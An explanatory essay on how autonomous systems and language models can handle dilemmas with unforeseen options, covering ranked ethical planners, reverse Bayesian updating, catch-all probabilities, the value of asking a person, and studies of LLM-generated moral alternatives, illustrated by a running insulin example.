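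### When every plan breaks a principle

Sometimes an agent's usual plans fail and every alternative breaks some principle. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues designed a program for an unmanned aircraft to handle such cases. The program has a list of ethical concerns for each phase of flight, ranked by seriousness. When its usual plans run out, it requests new ones from a separate planner, which marks the concerns that each plan might violate. The program then chooses the plan whose worst violation is least serious. If two plans tie, it works down the ranks until one has fewer violations.

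| Emergency | Plan | Concerns at risk, with rank | Chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail on the runway | Turn left | Runway lights (2), own aircraft (1) | Yes |
| | Turn right | A member of staff (3), own aircraft (1) | No |
| | Go straight on | A manned aircraft (4) | No |
| Fuel runs low | Land in a field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) | No |
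| | Land in a field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) | No |
| | Land on an empty road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) | Yes |

The program always returns an answer, unlike the systems that return no policy when every policy breaks a principle. But it ignores how likely a violation is and how much harm it would do. Suppose Hal used the same method and gave his life and Carla's the same top rank. Taking the insulin puts both lives at risk and waiting puts only his at risk, so by this method he should wait, even though his chance of dying is 84 per cent if he waits and 25 per cent if he takes the insulin.

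Dennis and colleagues used a model checker, a program that explores every path through a formal model, to test a third emergency. Another aircraft approaches head-on, and turning right, as the rules of the air require, fails to evade it. The checker examined 54 states and confirmed that whenever the chosen plan violates a concern, every untried plan violates one at least as serious. A later version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), describes the agent as choosing, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan".

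The check doesn't show that the agent's beliefs are true or that the planner has found every plan. It also doesn't test whether the ranking is right. In the printed code for the brake failure, the four ranks appear in reverse order, which would send the aircraft straight on towards the manned one. That choice would still pass a check against the ranking.

The planner is the part of this design that could supply options nobody had listed. A real route planner can find a path that no programmer wrote down, provided its map is right. In these tests, though, the researchers wrote the emergency plans for each scenario themselves. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a "consequence engine" that does a similar job for outcomes. It predicts each action's likely outcomes before the robot uses its ethical rules to choose between the actions.

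Updating a model when circumstances change is easier than adding new actions or consequences to it. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues describe a smart home in which being able to see has a utility of 10 in the evening and 0 at night, when people are asleep. A new context can change the utilities, goals and known facts, but not the lists of actions and consequences or the rules for what causes what. The system could therefore register that it is night, but not that somebody has lit a candle.

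### Discovering a new outcome

Classical decision theory assumes that a person knows every possible action and consequence, and is unsure only about which state of the world is actual. Discoveries break this assumption. Fracking was a new action, HIV was a new consequence, and the connection between American football and brain disease was a new link between a known action and a known consequence.

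Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for adjusting probabilities when someone discovers a new outcome. If the new outcome has probability δ, the rule multiplies each old probability by 1 − δ, so the ratios between the old ones stay the same. It is called reverse Bayesianism because ruling the new outcome out again, by ordinary Bayesian updating, would restore the original probabilities.

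Suppose Hal learns that Carla's lodger depends on the same insulin. He adds the outcome "only the lodger dies" and gives it a probability of 0.2.

| Outcome of taking the insulin | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Only Hal dies | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Only Carla dies | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Hal and Carla both die | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Only the lodger dies | Not listed | 0.2 |

With each death counted as −10, the expected utility of taking the insulin at once falls from −5 to −6. The expected utility of waiting remains −8.4, so Hal should still take the insulin immediately unless the probability of the new outcome is above 68 per cent.

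This assumes that the discovery doesn't change the odds for waiting. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, examine the condition behind this assumption, that the results of different actions are independent. They expect it to hold for the risks that fracking will contaminate groundwater and that imported gas will catch fire, but not for the risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex, because both of those risks depend on how common the virus is.

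The rule doesn't give a value for δ. Chakravarty and colleagues assume that people learn it when they make the discovery, which is optimistic, since early reports of a new danger rarely include a reliable figure. Courts may help provide one. Their *Tort Liability and Unawareness* (2024) compares negligence with strict liability, under which people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. They argue that negligence has an advantage when people are unaware of some dangers, because a court that sets a standard of care also spreads information about how likely the harm is.

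Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, object that the ratios should sometimes change. Suppose your partner says she has to work late, but you see her enter your best friend's house and conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for you. An affair now seems less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, because planning a party would also explain what you saw.

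Hal's discovery has a similar effect. If the lodger also needs replacement insulin, there may be less for Carla, so her death becomes more likely relative to nobody dying. Hal might assign 0.4 to nobody dying and 0.2 to only Carla dying, and leave the other three figures as they are in the last column. Taking the insulin is then worth −6.8.

A defender of the rule could treat this as two steps, first adding the lodger to the possibilities and then revising Carla's chances. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as artificial, because nothing further has happened to justify the second step. They are probably right about how people think, but keeping the ratios is still a sensible default for a program that can change them when the new outcome is relevant to the old ones.

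### Keeping some probability in reserve

Hal can also prepare for a discovery by setting aside some probability for "something else", which philosophers call a catch-all. Many of them think the idea is defective, but de Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that the case against it fails. In her view, people who become aware of something new are learning to tell apart possibilities they had previously lumped together.

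Whoever is right, a catch-all needs a worth as well as a probability if it is to affect a decision. Suppose Hal reserves 5 per cent for unlisted results of taking the insulin and gives them an average utility of w. Taking it at once is then worth

0.95 × (−5) + 0.05w = −4.75 + 0.05w

This is better than −8.4 as long as w is above −73. Hal should take the insulin unless he thinks whatever he has overlooked would be, on average, worse than seven deaths. He can reasonably judge that to be unlikely even though he doesn't know what the overlooked outcome is.

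The calculation should also allow for surprises if Hal waits. Carla might come round with a spare dose, for example. If Hal gives unlisted outcomes the same probability and value under both actions, they cancel out, and the action with the better listed outcomes still ranks higher. A catch-all therefore affects his choice only if he has a reason to expect more surprises, or worse ones, from one action than from the other.

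Hal may well have such a reason. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, point out that people seem to learn which situations are likely to contain things they haven't thought of. Someone who has never broken into a house should expect more surprises during a break-in than at home. A program could estimate how likely such surprises are by recording how often each kind of action had led to a result that wasn't in its model. But even a large reserve would not give Hal a new option.

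### What is a phone call to Carla worth?

Hal couldn't ask Carla anything in the original model, but a designer can add "ask" to his actions without knowing how she will answer.

The value of information is how much a person's expected utility improves when they learn something before choosing. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that Carla has a spare supply, in which case Hal doesn't endanger her by taking the insulin. If she has no spare, taking it gives her an 80 per cent chance of dying. Hal's own risk is 25 per cent if he takes it and 84 per cent if he waits, as before.

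| Hal's plan | Carla has a spare | Carla has no spare | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take it without asking | −2.5 | −10.5 | −6.5 |
| Wait without asking | −8.4 | −8.4 | −8.4 |
| Ask, and take it only if she has a spare | −2.5 | −8.4 | −5.45 |

If Hal doesn't ask Carla, he should take the insulin. Asking her first raises his expected utility by 1.05, or about a tenth of a life, so he should call her unless the call itself would lower his expected utility by more than that.

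For Hal, the main drawback is the delay. It matters only if she has a spare, because otherwise he will wait anyway. On these figures, the call is worthwhile if his chance of dying before it ends is below 28 per cent. If his risk of death is a constant 60 per cent per hour, he has about 20 minutes for the call.

Carla's answer has no value if it can't change what he does. If her risk without a spare were 50 per cent instead of 80, taking the insulin would be better whether or not she had a spare, and he shouldn't spend time calling. Carla also has to be fairly honest. Suppose that when she has a spare, she denies it 30 per cent of the time because she would like to keep her insulin. The value of asking then falls from 1.05 to about 0.17.

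The best reason to call may be that Carla could offer something the model leaves out, such as bringing him a dose or driving him to hospital. We can't calculate the value of answers we haven't thought of, so the figure of 1.05 is probably too low.

The same reasoning applies to a machine that can refer a decision to a person. Referring the decision is worthwhile if there is time and the person may know or notice something that would change the choice. There is no time when an aircraft's brakes have just failed, but courts can often wait, and can grant an interim injunction that keeps things as they are until they have heard the evidence. Hal's position is harder because he will probably die if nothing changes.

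### Asking a language model for more options

Language models can suggest options from an ordinary description of a problem, without a diagram. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, tested how well they do this. The researchers assembled 307 dilemmas with two options each. About half came from film plots, and the rest were risky situations that an AI system might face. They added two alternatives to each dilemma:

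- A **compromise** keeps an important aim from each side by means of a definite trade-off. Hal might take half the insulin and leave money for more.
- A **reframed alternative** changes the problem by bringing in a new principle, an overlooked person, or a different timescale or institution. Hal might call an ambulance.

People wrote the alternatives for 164 of the dilemmas and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143, with the researchers filtering out unsuitable ones. Five people judged each dilemma, and 15 language models also made choices. The table shows how often the people and the models preferred one of the two alternatives over both original options.

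| Who chose | When people wrote the alternatives | When GPT-5 wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| All 15 models, on average | 41.0% | 82.0% |

Both people and models often chose something other than the original options, and they chose compromises more often than reframed alternatives. They rarely chose either in the film dilemmas about safety and security, a category that might well include Hal's problem.

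The gap between the last two columns is a reason to be wary of letting one language model check another's suggestions. People liked both sets of alternatives about equally, but the models chose GPT-5's twice as often. The two sets belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain part of the gap. A shared preference among language models for a certain style of answer would also explain it, and Choi and colleagues can't rule that out.

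In a second experiment, 13 models wrote alternatives for the 164 dilemmas that people had already worked on. The researchers evaluated three of these models in detail. The next table shows how often each writer's alternatives won head-to-head comparisons.

| Writer | Compromise, overall | Compromise, feasibility | Reframed, overall | Reframed, feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29.3% | 33.3% | 23.7% | 43.0% |
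| GPT-5 | 58.0% | 49.8% | 67.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 57.3% | 55.2% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 57.2% | 59.5% | 53.5% | 33.8% |

All three models beat the human writers overall. Expert evaluators using checklists also gave the models higher marks on nearly every point, including ethical ones. GPT-5 was best at balancing aims and reframing problems, but its ideas were not the most practical. The human writers had graduate training but weren't specialists in the situations described, so a doctor might have done better on a medical dilemma. Stronger language models have since appeared.

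These results are good evidence that language models can suggest options a designer has missed, but weaker evidence that those options would work, because the evaluators only read short descriptions and nobody tried the options. The models were also told to look for a compromise or a new frame, whereas a system in use would first have to detect that its list of options was too short.

### What checks the suggestions?

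Several systems combine a language model with a formal method, and each checks something different. In *DeLLMa* (2024), a language model lists possible states of the world, estimates their probabilities and assigns utilities, and the system then chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The language model could list outcomes that Hal had missed, but no step adds new actions. The final calculation ensures only that the choice is consistent with the language model's lists and numbers.

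*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a stricter check. A language model proposes an action in each state, and a model checker tests whether the resulting policy meets a safety requirement. But someone has to write the formal model first, and the checker can't test an action that the formal model doesn't include.

Other systems check the reasoning or the type of action. *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (2024) uses a logic solver to refine a language model's ethical explanations until they are valid. A valid explanation can still rest on a false premise, such as that the chemist is open. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) proposes a guard that blocks any action that doesn't fit a morally permissible type, although in some settings it can only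 estimate whether an action fits.

None of these checks can establish whether Hal could get insulin by some new route. A sensor, a database or a person has to supply that fact. Before a formal model can use the new option, somebody also has to list its outcomes and the values they affect. That person should then reconsider the old options, since a new option can make an old one impermissible, as shared custody could.

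New suggestions also look better than they should, because nobody has had time to think of what could go wrong. Suppose a language model suggests that Hal take half the insulin and lists a single outcome, that both people live. The suggestion then has a utility of 0, compared with −5 for taking all the insulin. But half may be too little to keep either of them alive. If Hal assigns some probability to both dying, at a utility of −20, the suggestion is better only if that probability is below 25 per cent, which he should check with a doctor or pharmacist.
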